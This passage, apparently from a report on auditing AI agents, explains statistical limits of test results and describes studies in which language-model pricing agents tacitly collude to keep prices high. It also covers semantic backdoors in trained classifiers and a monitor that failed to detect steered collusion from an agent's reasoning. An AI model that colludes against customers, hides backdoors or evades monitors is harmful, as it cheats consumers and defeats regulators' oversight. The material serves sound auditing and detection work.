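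A single failure in the 520 tests can count in the retailer's favour. At a 1% failure rate the auditor would expect about five failures, so seeing only one favours the 0.5% rate over the 1% rate by about 7 to 1. When the choice is between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, a single failure weakly favours the higher rate.

Anyone who reports zero failures should also give the number of tests. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which examines AI developers' published evaluations, notes that a 0% failure rate reported without the number of tests or a rounding rule may not mean zero failures. One failure in 300 tests rounds to 0%, the same figure as no failures in 12.

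### When 300 chats are fewer than 300 tests

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the result of one chat doesn't help predict the next. Repeated runs of one agent often break that assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance* gives the example of a result OpenAI reported from many attempts at a single task. Those attempts may show how the model handles that task, but they can't replace a sample of different tasks.

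Suppose the auditor's 300 chats consist of ten scripts, each run 30 times. If the agent handles a script well once, it will probably do so again, so the later runs add little information. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than randomness between runs. Another run of an old script is as informative as a new script when the correlation is 0, and adds nothing when it is 1.

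A standard formula from survey statistics gives the effective sample size by dividing the number of chats by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of runs per script and ICC is the correlation between runs of the same script. With ten scripts, 30 runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 300 chats are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 14%, compared with 1% for 300 independent chats. Sixty scripts with five runs each would be equivalent to 100 independent chats and lower the limit to 3%. The formula is only a rough guide when there are no failures, partly because the auditor then can't estimate the correlation from her own data, but it is still a good reason to write more scripts before adding more runs.

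The auditor needs some repeat runs, because with only one run per script she can't tell whether the agent always fails a script or failed it by chance. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* notes that many benchmarks report only one run per agent.

In the extreme case, repeated runs produce identical responses. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) describes three supposedly separate runs where this happened because the researchers had set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. But auditors can't assume that such settings will always make runs identical. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), repeated runs can vary substantially even under settings that users expect to remove randomness, and small early differences grow as an agent takes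 more steps.

Chats can also fail together because they share a cause. Fifty customers who ask for a human during the same staff shortage give only one piece of evidence about staffing. If all the chats use the same account, the agent may treat the later ones as a nuisance. An auditor who ignores these links will underestimate her uncertainty, even when her estimate of the failure rate is about right. The best protection is to vary the scripts, accounts, days and hours.

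### Updates and repeated audits

Spreading the chats over several weeks, however, gives the agent time to change. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how far old records can predict an agent's risk after a change. Its method requires everything else to stay the same, so an undeclared change to a tool, the software that serves the model, or the model behind a fixed name makes the old records unrepresentative.

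The same applies to a regulator's test. If the vendor updates the agent halfway through 300 clean chats, the auditor has 150 clean chats with each version, and the limit for each is about 2%. After the next update, she has no limit for the agent customers are using. The old results are still evidence about how the retailer treated people in March, and they may help her guess what the new version does, but not with 95% confidence.

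An outsider may never learn of an update. She can ask the retailer for version numbers and dates, or run a few fixed scripts every day and watch for a sudden change in the replies. The daily scripts are more likely to reveal a new tone or a new menu than a small change in how often a rare failure occurs.

Testing again after every update raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a compliant agent every week, with a 5% false positive rate, has a 93% chance of flagging it at least once in a year. She could keep the yearly chance below 5% by dividing the weekly rate by 52, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction, but she would then miss more real failures. It is probably better to treat a weekly alarm as a reason to run a larger test with fresh chats. Cen and Alur warn that the problem gets worse when the number of audits is not fixed in advance and depends on earlier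 results, as it does in most investigations.

### Comparing two customers

Paired tests require a different calculation. Suppose the auditor sends 200 pairs of customers to the Fresno retailer. The two customers in each pair are identical except that A writes in English and B in Spanish. In 156 pairs, both get the same result. In 30 pairs only A reaches a person in time, and in 14 only B does.

McNemar's test, the standard method for such data, excludes the 156 matching pairs because they don't show which customer the agent favours. If language made no difference, each of the other 44 pairs would be as likely to favour A as B, like a coin toss. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 256 / 44, or about 5.8. A value at least that large would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time (p ≈ 0.016). The exact coin-toss probability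 is 2.3%.

The 14 pairs that favoured the Spanish speaker show how much the agent's behaviour varies for reasons unrelated to any bias against Spanish speakers, so an auditor who published only the 30 would mislead her readers. The difference in success rates is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 14. If the auditor had decided in advance to tolerate a gap of 5 points, she could not reject the presumption that the retailer complies, even though she has good evidence of a gap.

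Smaller audits provide much weaker evidence. In 50 pairs, similar proportions would give a split of about eight against three, and 11 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven more than a fifth of the time. A larger sample doesn't correct for badly matched pairs. If the Spanish messages are vaguer than the English ones, testing 2,000 pairs will only measure the effect of the vagueness more precisely.

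### A field test of Instacart's prices

The best recent example of such a comparison in a live market used people rather than software and did not match them in pairs. In September 2025, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative worked with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union to test Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform that owns AI pricing software called Eversight. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests, each at a different store. Volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, put the same 18 to 20 items in their carts and took screenshots without buying anything. Most joined by video call, and one group met in a conference room.

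In all, 437 people reported prices, and the researchers analysed 193 submissions after removing incomplete or incorrect ones. About 74% of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Basket totals differed by about 7% on average. At one Seattle store, the same groceries cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93.

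The design provides strong evidence that prices differed between shoppers, because everyone looked at the same store at the same moment. Losing more than half the submissions could affect the averages, but it hardly affects this finding, since two valid screenshots with different prices are enough to establish it. The estimate that a family might pay $1,200 more a year is even less certain than the averages, because it applies the 7% gap to a full year of groceries, and a family that Instacart moved between price groups would sometimes get the low price.

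The design provides much weaker evidence about why the prices differed. The volunteers used their own accounts, so they varied in many ways at once. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender and income and found no statistically meaningful link. Instacart told them it assigned shoppers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data in its price experiments. The results fit that explanation but do not confirm it. The study averaged fewer than 40 usable shoppers per store, and they were not representative of the population, so the researchers could have missed a modest link to income.

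Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025, as Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported. In a statement, the company said the tests had fallen short of customers' expectations and again denied basing prices on personal data or individual shopping behaviour.

Settling that question requires the company's internal records. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices. The orders are part of a market study and are not a finding that any of the companies broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*).

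### Why half the flagged firms may be innocent

A regulator that tests a whole market, rather than one firm, can wrongly flag many compliant firms even with an accurate test. Suppose 5% of the 1,000 retailers it tests are offenders. The test flags 90% of offenders (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of compliant firms (its specificity). It therefore flags 45 of the 50 offenders and about 47 of the 950 compliant firms, so about half of the roughly 92 flagged retailers have done nothing wrong.

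The share depends heavily on how common offending is.

| Offenders among 1,000 firms | Offenders flagged | Compliant firms flagged | Share of flagged firms that are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 50 | 45 | about 47 | 51% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% |

A regulator can improve its odds by testing firms that already attract complaints, which moves it towards the bottom row. It can also retest the flagged firms. In the 5% case, a second test with independent errors would flag about 40 of the 45 offenders and only two or three of the innocent firms.

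The errors may well not be independent, though. If the model that grades the transcripts misreads a particular retailer's wording, it will probably do so again. The follow-up should therefore use a different method, such as having a person read the transcripts or asking the retailer for its logs. If half the firms on a list are innocent, a regulator can still use it to decide which firms to send written questions, but not which to accuse publicly.

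### Failures found by searching

So far the auditor has measured how often an agent fails customers who behave in some ordinary way. A red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a system fail, will get a different failure rate. In Park and colleagues' study, for instance, students recorded far more failures from the same shopping assistant when they had AI help. Kaur points out more generally that a failure rate depends on the test procedure and the scoring rule as well as the agent.

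To estimate the harm from a failure found by searching, the auditor needs to know how often the failure recurs and how many real customers would trigger it. Suppose an adaptive simulated customer finds that the agent ignores a request for "a human being". The auditor runs that wording in 100 fresh chats, not counting the one that revealed the fault, and the agent fails in 40. If one customer in 200 uses those words, the fault affects about 0.2% of customers. The auditor needs to report both figures, because the 40% alone would badly exaggerate the problem, and the 0.2% alone would hide that customers who use this wording have a 40% chance of getting stuck.

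For some duties, such as not claiming to be human, how often the agent breaks the rule matters less. If the agent makes that claim and does so again when the auditor repeats the chat, the auditor has shown that it can break the rule, and no number of chats without a violation could disprove that.

A search that finds no failures can also be useful evidence, provided that it usually succeeds against unsafe agents and usually fails against safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If a search breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary clean tests for a one-in-a-thousand problem. If it breaks 90% of both, a failed attempt provides no evidence either way. Red teams often advertise how many systems they break, but the auditor should also ask how many of those systems were safe.

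### Choosing tests to fill gaps in the logs

An auditor with access to a company's logs may be able to run fewer tests. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes a way to choose extra tests, called probes, so that the logs and probes together resemble what the agent will face. The logs come from a similar system, such as an older version of the agent.

In a simplified example, refund requests and requests to speak to a person are each expected to make up half of a new agent's work, but 90% of the logs are about refunds and 10% are about reaching a person. For each category, the method squares the gap between the expected share and the share of the logs, then divides by the share of the logs. Adding the results gives the chi-squared mismatch, which here is 0.16/0.9 + 0.16/0.1, or about 1.78. The division gives heavy weight to categories that the logs barely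 cover.

The auditor can run one probe for every three logged chats. Splitting the probes evenly lowers the mismatch to 0.56, while using them all on requests for a person lowers it to 0.14. In the full method, each category is a situation combined with an action the agent takes in it, and the probes have to reach that situation by a possible route. For example, testing a customer's fourth request for a person requires making the first three. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a lower mismatch gives a tighter limit on the error of the final estimate.

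In a small simulated maze with 100 logged runs, five well-chosen probes gave a mean squared error of 0.085, against 0.744 for running the agent five times. With 200 probes, the errors were 0.004 and 0.006 respectively. Running the agent worked slightly better in one of seven settings of a driving simulator. The method therefore helps most when each test is expensive, which is true of road trials but less so of chats.

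A regulator with only a chat window could not use Li and colleagues' method, because it requires logs and the probability of each action the agent might take. In the probes, the auditor chooses the actions instead of the agent, and the method then reweights the results to estimate how the agent would have done. It estimates an average score, whereas a regulator usually cares about the worst outcomes, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. She can still borrow the idea by comparing her scripts with what real customers ask about and adding chats on topics the scripts barely cover.

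### Mystery shopping a model-training service

Researchers at the University of Szeged have designed a test they call mystery shopping, although nobody talks to an agent (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*). A consumer protection authority poses as a client of a company that trains AI models. The authority supplies images and instructions, receives a trained image classifier and checks whether the company has hidden a semantic backdoor in it. Such a backdoor makes the model respond in a chosen way to an unrelated kind of image, for example by labelling pictures of fruit as horses.

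The authority trains its own reference pool of 14 clean models and 14 with backdoors. It then measures how far the company's model is from the clean ones and flags the model if the distance exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

With the best settings, the method classified all 28 models correctly, for a J of 1.00. With so few models, the 95% lower limit on J is only 0.80, calculated as for a run of clean chats. Detection was harder when some of the backdoored models came from a company that knew the method and had trained them to imitate a clean model. On a varied set of 50 models, J was 0.68 with a reference pool of 28 and 0.72 with a pool of 180. A J of 0.72 means 86% accuracy on that evenly split set. If both sensitivity and specificity were 86% and 5% of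 companies planted backdoors, about three-quarters of the flagged companies would be innocent.

The authority also needs the trained model itself, and the method that worked best against such companies requires access to the model's internals. The authority must also know exactly how the company was supposed to train the model, so the test can't be used on models built on a company's private data. Preparing the pool takes about a hundred times the resources needed to train one model, although the authority can reuse it for as long as the task stays secret. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the test could also flag a company that only cut the training short to save money.

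The reference pool is the part most worth copying for customer service, because it lets an auditor measure sensitivity and specificity instead of assuming them. She could set up some agents that transfer customers promptly and others told to stall, run her handover test on all of them, and count how many of each it flags. The pool would need to be fairly large, because even if the test flagged none of 20 agents that transfer promptly, its false positive rate could still be as high as 14%.

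## Testing pricing and bargaining agents against simulated rivals

A customer service agent that stalls one simulated customer will probably stall the next one who behaves the same way. A pricing agent is harder to test because its best price depends on what its rivals charge, so an auditor who simulates those rivals influences the result she is measuring.

Economists study the problem in simple simulated markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use one in which two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make. Both choose a price at the same moment, round after round. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are

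q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

and its profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The competitive price is about $1.47. At that price neither seller can earn more by changing its own price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92.

Each seller earns 33.8 a round at the monopoly price and 22.3 at the competitive price. But a seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 earns about 41 in that round, and its rival earns about 20. High prices therefore last only if each seller expects the other to retaliate against a cut. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices up in this way without communicating.

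A test with a scripted rival can easily miss collusion. If the script always charges $1.47, the most profitable reply is also $1.47, so an agent that colludes whenever it can charges the same price as one that never does. If the script always charges $1.92, a good profit-maximiser should eventually learn that the rival never retaliates and cut its own price to about $1.66. The script has removed the threat of retaliation that makes collusion work, so the price cut looks like healthy competition even if the agent would collude with a rival that retaliates.

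### Feeding an algorithm invented market conditions

In a 2018 article on competition law for autonomous agents, the economist Joseph Harrington discussed two ways to examine a pricing algorithm. An authority could read the code or run the algorithm on invented inputs and watch the prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, call the second approach dynamic testing. The authority uses what it learns to decide whether to prohibit the algorithm.

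In the market above, a tester might give the algorithm a history in which both sellers charged $1.80, then have the rival cut its price to $1.60 for one round. If the algorithm responds with about $1.53, that would not be evidence of punishment, because any seller would earn the most in that round by charging that price. If it drops to $1.40 for several rounds and then returns to $1.80, it has given up profit in a way that makes sense mainly as punishment.

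Even that pattern needs a control, so the tester should also feed in a price rise. If the algorithm "punishes" that too, it may just be reacting badly to change. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) cites work by Epivent and Lambin on Q-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which price is most profitable in each situation. These algorithms punished price rises as well as price cuts, even when they had settled below the competitive price.

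Unlike the kettle test, a dynamic test usually needs a running copy of the algorithm. Without one, an outsider could expose a live pricing agent to a rival's price cut only by opening a shop and selling something. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a firm could bring its algorithm to the regulator or upload it to a cloud service. The regulator could give every firm the same test with fixed pass criteria, or choose inputs that suit each market. A common test makes results comparable, but it may not include the conditions in which a particular algorithm colludes.

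Algorithms that keep learning while in use pose a further difficulty, because behavior learned with one rival may not carry over to another, including an auditor's script. Conjeaud and colleagues also cite a finding by Eschenbaum and colleagues that Q-learning algorithms trained outside the market where they operate do not collude there.

### Language models that keep prices high

Early studies of collusion mostly used Q-learning, which needs a long and costly training period before it prices well, whereas a language model can start pricing without one. Fish and colleagues gave each of two sellers a pricing agent built on GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 rounds. Each agent received the last 100 rounds of prices, along with its own sales and profit, and could write notes for its next round. The agents could not communicate with each other, and neither was told the demand formula or that its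 rival was a computer.

The researchers tested two sets of instructions in 21 runs each. Both asked for the highest long-run profit. The first added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion, and a shopkeeper could have written either in good faith. Prices ended above the competitive level with both. The first led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's, while prices with the second averaged about $1.69.

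To find out why, the researchers rewound runs to an early round and replaced the agent's notes. Notes about avoiding a price war raised the next price by about 4 cents on average, and notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The agents seem to keep prices high partly because they expect retaliation, although the effect of any one note was small.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and again got prices above the competitive level, by about 22% at an average of $1.79. Asking a model how it will behave is no substitute for testing it. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, its answer was no.

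The profit-focused agent's prices also depended on its rival. When agents with the two different sets of instructions competed, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the profit-focused agent charged less than it did against a copy of itself. An auditor who tested it only against the other version would have underestimated how high its prices could go.

### How the choice of rivals changes the result

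In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) systematically varied the rivals. They used versions of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A "patient" agent had instructions to value future profit almost as much as present profit, while a "short-sighted" one counted only profit from the current round.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
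|---|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Patient agent and short-sighted agent | $1.62 | 10% |
| One agent sees its rival's past prices, the other does not | $1.58 | 7% |
| Larger model and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning algorithm that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
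| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

The same patient agent could therefore look collusive or competitive depending on its rival. It settled on a price 22% above the competitive level against a copy of itself, but stayed close to that level against the fixed Q-learning algorithm. Differences between the agents in patience, data and type of algorithm weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model kept its price high and steady, and the smaller one learned to follow it.

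The figures for three or more sellers probably overstate the effect of adding rivals. Keppo and colleagues compare every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand settings, the competitive price falls to about $1.33 for four sellers and $1.31 for five. If they kept those settings, the four agents priced about 23% above their own competitive price and the five about 15% above theirs. The five agents never settled, so their figure is an average of the lowest price in the last round. Extra sellers still made agreement slower and less stable, as economists would expect.

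Diversity is not a reliable cure, as Lee (2026) found in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Lee put the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a market with four sellers, in every combination of one, two or four models with equal numbers of each. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds. Lee measured collusion by the share of a monopolist's extra profit that the sellers captured:

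Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Sellers captured 79% of the extra profit in markets with four copies of Anthropic's Claude, 72% with four copies of Google's Gemini, and 24% with four copies of DeepSeek. Markets that mixed models were, as a group, no less collusive than uniform ones. Adding Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, made a market more collusive than the uniform markets of the models in it. Adding Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, made a market less collusive by the same comparison. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average uniform market.

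Lee's results therefore qualify the hopeful reading of Keppo and colleagues. Mixing different sellers can weaken collusion when they cannot follow one another's prices or do not value the future equally, but two different language models may still coordinate well. Gemini did most to raise prices in the mixed markets, yet it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. An auditor who looked for the most profitable seller would therefore pick one of the followers instead of Gemini.

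A test should record prices as well as profits. The prices set by four copies of OpenAI's model drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove customers away and left the sellers with none of the extra profit. Judged by profit alone, this result could look like competition, and the test would pass sellers that harmed both themselves and their customers.

In Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations of Q-learning, collusion weakened when the two sellers changed their prices at different times, unless each could see the other's current price. A test in which all sellers reprice at once may therefore find collusion that would not arise between two shops with different schedules. An auditor should copy the real timing if she knows it.

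No single rival is enough, because each one answers a different question.

| Simulated rival | What a pass shows | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Script that always charges the competitive price | The agent can match a low price | Any tendency to collude |
| Script that always charges a high price | The agent undercuts a rival that never retaliates | Collusion that depends on retaliation |
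| Script that retaliates and then forgives | The agent competes despite a threat | Collusion that needs some other signal |
| Copy of the agent | The agent does not collude with itself | Collusion with other models |
| Agents that real rivals use | The agent competes in something like its own market | Changes after any rival switches or updates its agent |

Almost every test should include a copy of the agent as a rival, because one vendor may supply several sellers in the same town. There is also some evidence from a real market, in a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues that Lee recounts. It found that margins in places with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Testing one station's software against a fixed price would have missed this rise.

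### Agents that buy, bid and bargain

Buyers can collude as well. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, with the higher bidder paying its own bid. Competing agents should bid roughly the full value and make almost no profit. When told in their instructions that lower bids mean higher profits, the agents often bid well below the value, and each earned an average profit of 11.5% of the value per auction. When told instead that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6%. The researchers ran each version only 12 times, but the gap is large.

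An auditor also has to check more than prices. Lee describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which agents for two firms chose how much to produce of two products. Each firm withdrew from the product the other could make more cheaply, so they divided the market without communicating. An auditor who checked only whether two sellers charged similar prices for the same product would find little to compare.

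Platforms and sellers may both learn to exploit AI agents that shop for consumers. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study by Affonso of "vertical tacit collusion", in which the two independently learn complementary strategies that take advantage of the agents' biases. An auditor looking for this would need to simulate both the platform's ranking and the seller's offers, since testing either alone could miss the combined effect.

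Haggling is harder to score than posted prices because there is often no correct answer. Suppose the Fresno retailer uses an agent to buy kettles, and the auditor plays a supplier. The agent may pay up to $30 and the supplier will accept $20, so any price in between benefits both. A supplier who opens at $40 and gives way slowly may get $28, while one who opens at $25 will get at most $25. Neither result shows that the agent did anything wrong.

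The auditor can still run a paired test by sending two suppliers who make exactly the same offers and differ only in, say, the size of their business. She should script both suppliers, because an adaptive supplier might concede faster in one negotiation than in the other and so cause the difference in results. She can also check whether the agent makes false statements, such as a claim that another supplier has offered $22. In a simulated market she knows whether that offer exists, but in a real one she would need the retailer's records.

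### Auditing the seller's market data

Hartline and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing rivals by auditing what a seller did in its real market. The auditor collects the price the seller posted in each round and how much it sold. She then estimates how much more the seller could have earned with different prices if its rivals had still behaved as they did. This shortfall is called regret. A seller that keeps its price high only because it expects retaliation gives up profit in every round, so its regret is high.

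Best-in-hindsight regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. If u_t(p) is the profit from charging p in round t, and p_t is the price the seller actually posted, then over n rounds it is

(1/n) × [max over p of Σ u_t(p) − Σ u_t(p_t)]

Calibrated regret is stricter because it allows a separate replacement for each price the seller used:

(1/n) × max over σ of Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

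Here σ is a rule such as "whenever the seller posted 10, post 9, and otherwise change nothing".

A seller with three possible prices shows the difference.

| Rounds | Price posted | Profit per round at 8 | Profit per round at 9 | Profit per round at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 50 | 8 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The seller earned 50 × 40 + 50 × 50 = 4,500. Always charging 8 or always charging 9 would have earned 4,000, and always charging 10 would have earned 2,500. No single price would have earned more than the seller did, so its best-in-hindsight regret is −5 per round. But replacing every 10 with a 9 would have earned an extra 20 in each of 50 rounds. Averaged over all 100 rounds, that gives a calibrated regret of 10 per round.

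By switching prices, the seller showed it could tell the two kinds of round apart, perhaps because it knew when demand was strong. A competitive seller with that knowledge would have charged 9 in the first kind of round. The seller still passes a test based on best-in-hindsight regret, because charging 9 in every round would have done badly in the others.

Hartline and colleagues also prove that the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can miss collusion when neither seller has private information. They construct a market in which one seller manipulates a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, yet each seller's regret by this measure shrinks towards zero over time.

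The auditor does not see what a 9 would have earned in a round when the seller charged 10. Her original solution was to require the algorithm to try every price now and then, with a known probability, so that she could estimate the missing profits from those trials. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, where calibrated regret is called swap regret, gives a theorem on how much data this takes. There is a test that, with probability at least 1 − δ, passes a seller whose regret is at most r and fails one whose regret is more than 2r, after a number of rounds

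n = O((k × P / (α × r))² × log(k/δ))

Here k is the number of possible prices, P is the highest price and α is the lowest probability with which the algorithm tries any price. The O means that the formula omits a constant, so it shows how the amount of data grows but not the exact amount. Halving either α or the regret the auditor will tolerate quadruples the number of rounds. If a seller's regret lies between r and 2r, the theorem does not guarantee either result.

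With three prices, a maximum of $10, a 10% chance of trying each price, a tolerated regret of $1 a round and δ = 5%, the formula gives about 370,000 rounds, not counting the constant factor. A large online shop might produce that much data, but a petrol station that reprices hourly would need about 42 years. The theorem guarantees that this much data is enough, but a particular audit may well need less.

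Many sellers never try some prices. In their refined method, Hartline and colleagues therefore assume the worst about any price for which there is no evidence, and a seller passes only if its regret would still be low. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, much like a presumption that an agent does not comply. A language-model agent that settles on $1.80 and never changes its price would have trouble passing, even if $1.80 were a competitive price.

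A seller may be able to pass the audit without competing if the auditor doesn't know what its product costs to make. The auditor then accepts any cost within a plausible range that makes the seller's regret low. In the market at the start of this section, two sellers that charge $1.80 are colluding if their cost is $1, but that price is exactly competitive if their cost is about $1.38. In simulations of Q-learning, Hartline and colleagues found that the audit caught high prices when the permitted range of costs was narrow and accurate, but missed them when the range extended far above the true cost.

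They therefore suggest combining two approaches from American antitrust law. Failing the audit could be illegal in itself, as price-fixing is, while the regulator would investigate what costs are reasonable in each market. This would change the law considerably, because collusion without communication is currently legal in the United States. A seller that prices badly without colluding would also fail the audit, but Hartline argues that the requirement is fair because suitable algorithms are readily available.

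An auditor can use the data audit and the simulated rival together. In a simulated market she sets both demand and costs, so she can calculate regret exactly, without experiments or guesses about costs. She could use simulation to find out whether an agent is capable of colluding, and the seller's market data to find out whether the agent has been pricing competitively.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

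The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that reasoning agents should have to pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions. It says a regulator should assume that an agent will collude and require the firm to demonstrate otherwise, because neither the firm's instructions nor the agent's written reasoning reliably shows whether it will.

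The researchers paired copies of a small DeepSeek model in the two-seller market, with 20 runs of 300 rounds for each set of instructions. Agents told only to maximise profit charged an average of $1.67 and captured 44% of a monopolist's extra profit. When also told to avoid collusion, they captured only 19%, but the average price rose to $1.90, so both the sellers and their customers were worse off. The profit figures vary a lot between runs, but they provide no evidence that the instruction helped customers.

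The researchers then altered the model's internal activations to push it towards competition or collusion. The share of extra profit it captured ranged from 1% to 78%, but a separate model that read its reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34% throughout. A panel of seven models did no better at detecting the change. This is good evidence against relying on a model to detect collusion from an agent's reasoning, although the researchers had tampered with this agent. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, changing an agent's written plans changed its prices, so the text is still relevant.

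The proposed certificate would depend on the prices and profits an agent achieves. To pass, the agent would have to price near the competitive level, and low profits alone would not be enough. It would face varied rivals, including a copy of itself and programs already known to collude or compete. The test markets would be secret and change often. The certificate would cover one template of instructions, and a firm would lose it by adding its own instructions or retraining the model.

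One objection is that the simulated markets are too simple. The researchers reply that this could be said of any simulation, and that real markets probably make collusion easier because rivals meet repeatedly and demand is predictable. The first reply doesn't help a certifier much, because she has to predict what an agent will do after deployment. The second is plausible for some markets, but Keppo and colleagues and Conjeaud and colleagues found that realistic differences in data, patience and timing often weaken collusion. A certifier would have to show that results in the test market match those in at least some real markets.

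Another objection is that it is unfair to forbid software from following a rival's prices when people may lawfully do so. The paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is hard for people to sustain and hard for courts to prove. That reason no longer applies if software makes tacit collusion easy. This is the strongest part of the paper's case, but it supports a rule for any software that colludes easily, whether or not it reasons in words.

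Critics might also say that competition authorities can already infer collusion from market data. The researchers respond that high prices can have innocent causes and that reasoning agents leave no evidence of intent. Hartline's audit partly answers these objections because it needs no evidence of intent, but it requires a lot of data and a good estimate of costs. It also works only after the fact, when customers may already have paid too much, whereas certification could prevent the harm.

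It may be premature to presume that all reasoning agents collude, because models respond differently to instructions to avoid collusion. The DeepSeek model did not respond well to such instructions, but the researchers report that they worked better on GPT-5.4. Keppo and colleagues found that a similar instruction lowered GPT-5-mini's prices almost to cost in three of four pairings. These differences are a reason to test each agent.

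The hardest practical question is how much an agent can change before its certificate no longer applies. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, point out that a developer whose model has been penalised can change it by 1% and release it under a new name, and that nobody has settled when a modified agent becomes a new one. If a certificate remains valid after small changes, a firm might add one sentence about protecting profitability to its agent's prompt and get much higher prices, as happened with GPT-4. But if every change voids the certificate, firms will constantly need new tests. Keppo and colleagues' ten main combinations took about 2,200 hours of computing for one family of models in one imaginary market.

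## Where the test runs: sandboxes, supervised trials and live services

A pricing agent that earns a certificate in an imaginary market may behave differently in a real one, and a customer service agent that passes in a test shop may do the same. An auditor can run the Fresno handover test in three places. She can use a copy of the agent in a sandbox, a controlled environment separate from real customers. She can join a supervised trial, in which a firm tries the agent on a limited number of real users while a regulator watches. Or she can test the live service without telling the retailer. (Regulators use "sandbox" more loosely, for schemes that may include real customers or may involve no testing at all.)

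### The handover test in three places

For a sandbox test, the retailer or its vendor installs a copy of the agent, with its instructions and tools, and connects it to a dummy order system. The auditor runs a chat between the agent and the simulated customer with two dead kettles, then resets everything for the next run. She can run 3,000 chats overnight without using staff time, and she can create rare conditions, such as a refund tool that crashes halfway through a payment.

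But no staff are on duty in the sandbox, so the test can show that the agent requests a handover but not that a person arrives within 15 minutes. The dummy records may also be too tidy. Real accounts contain duplicate orders and half-finished returns, which may be what confuses the agent. The retailer also chooses which copy of the agent to supply, so it could supply one with more generous instructions than its shop uses. The auditor can ask for the instructions and settings of both versions and compare them, but the comparison won't reveal a change to a model that the vendor runs on its own servers.

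In a supervised trial, the retailer and the regulator first agree on which version of the agent will run, for how long and with how many customers. Real staff answer the handovers, although they may answer faster than usual because they know about the trial. Customers who volunteer are probably also more patient with an AI agent than most people are. If 600 customers use the agent for a month and none gets stuck, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate, but only for customers like these. The regulator could add simulated customers to raise problems that the volunteers don't have. The main drawback of a trial is that the agent's failures usually affect real customers.

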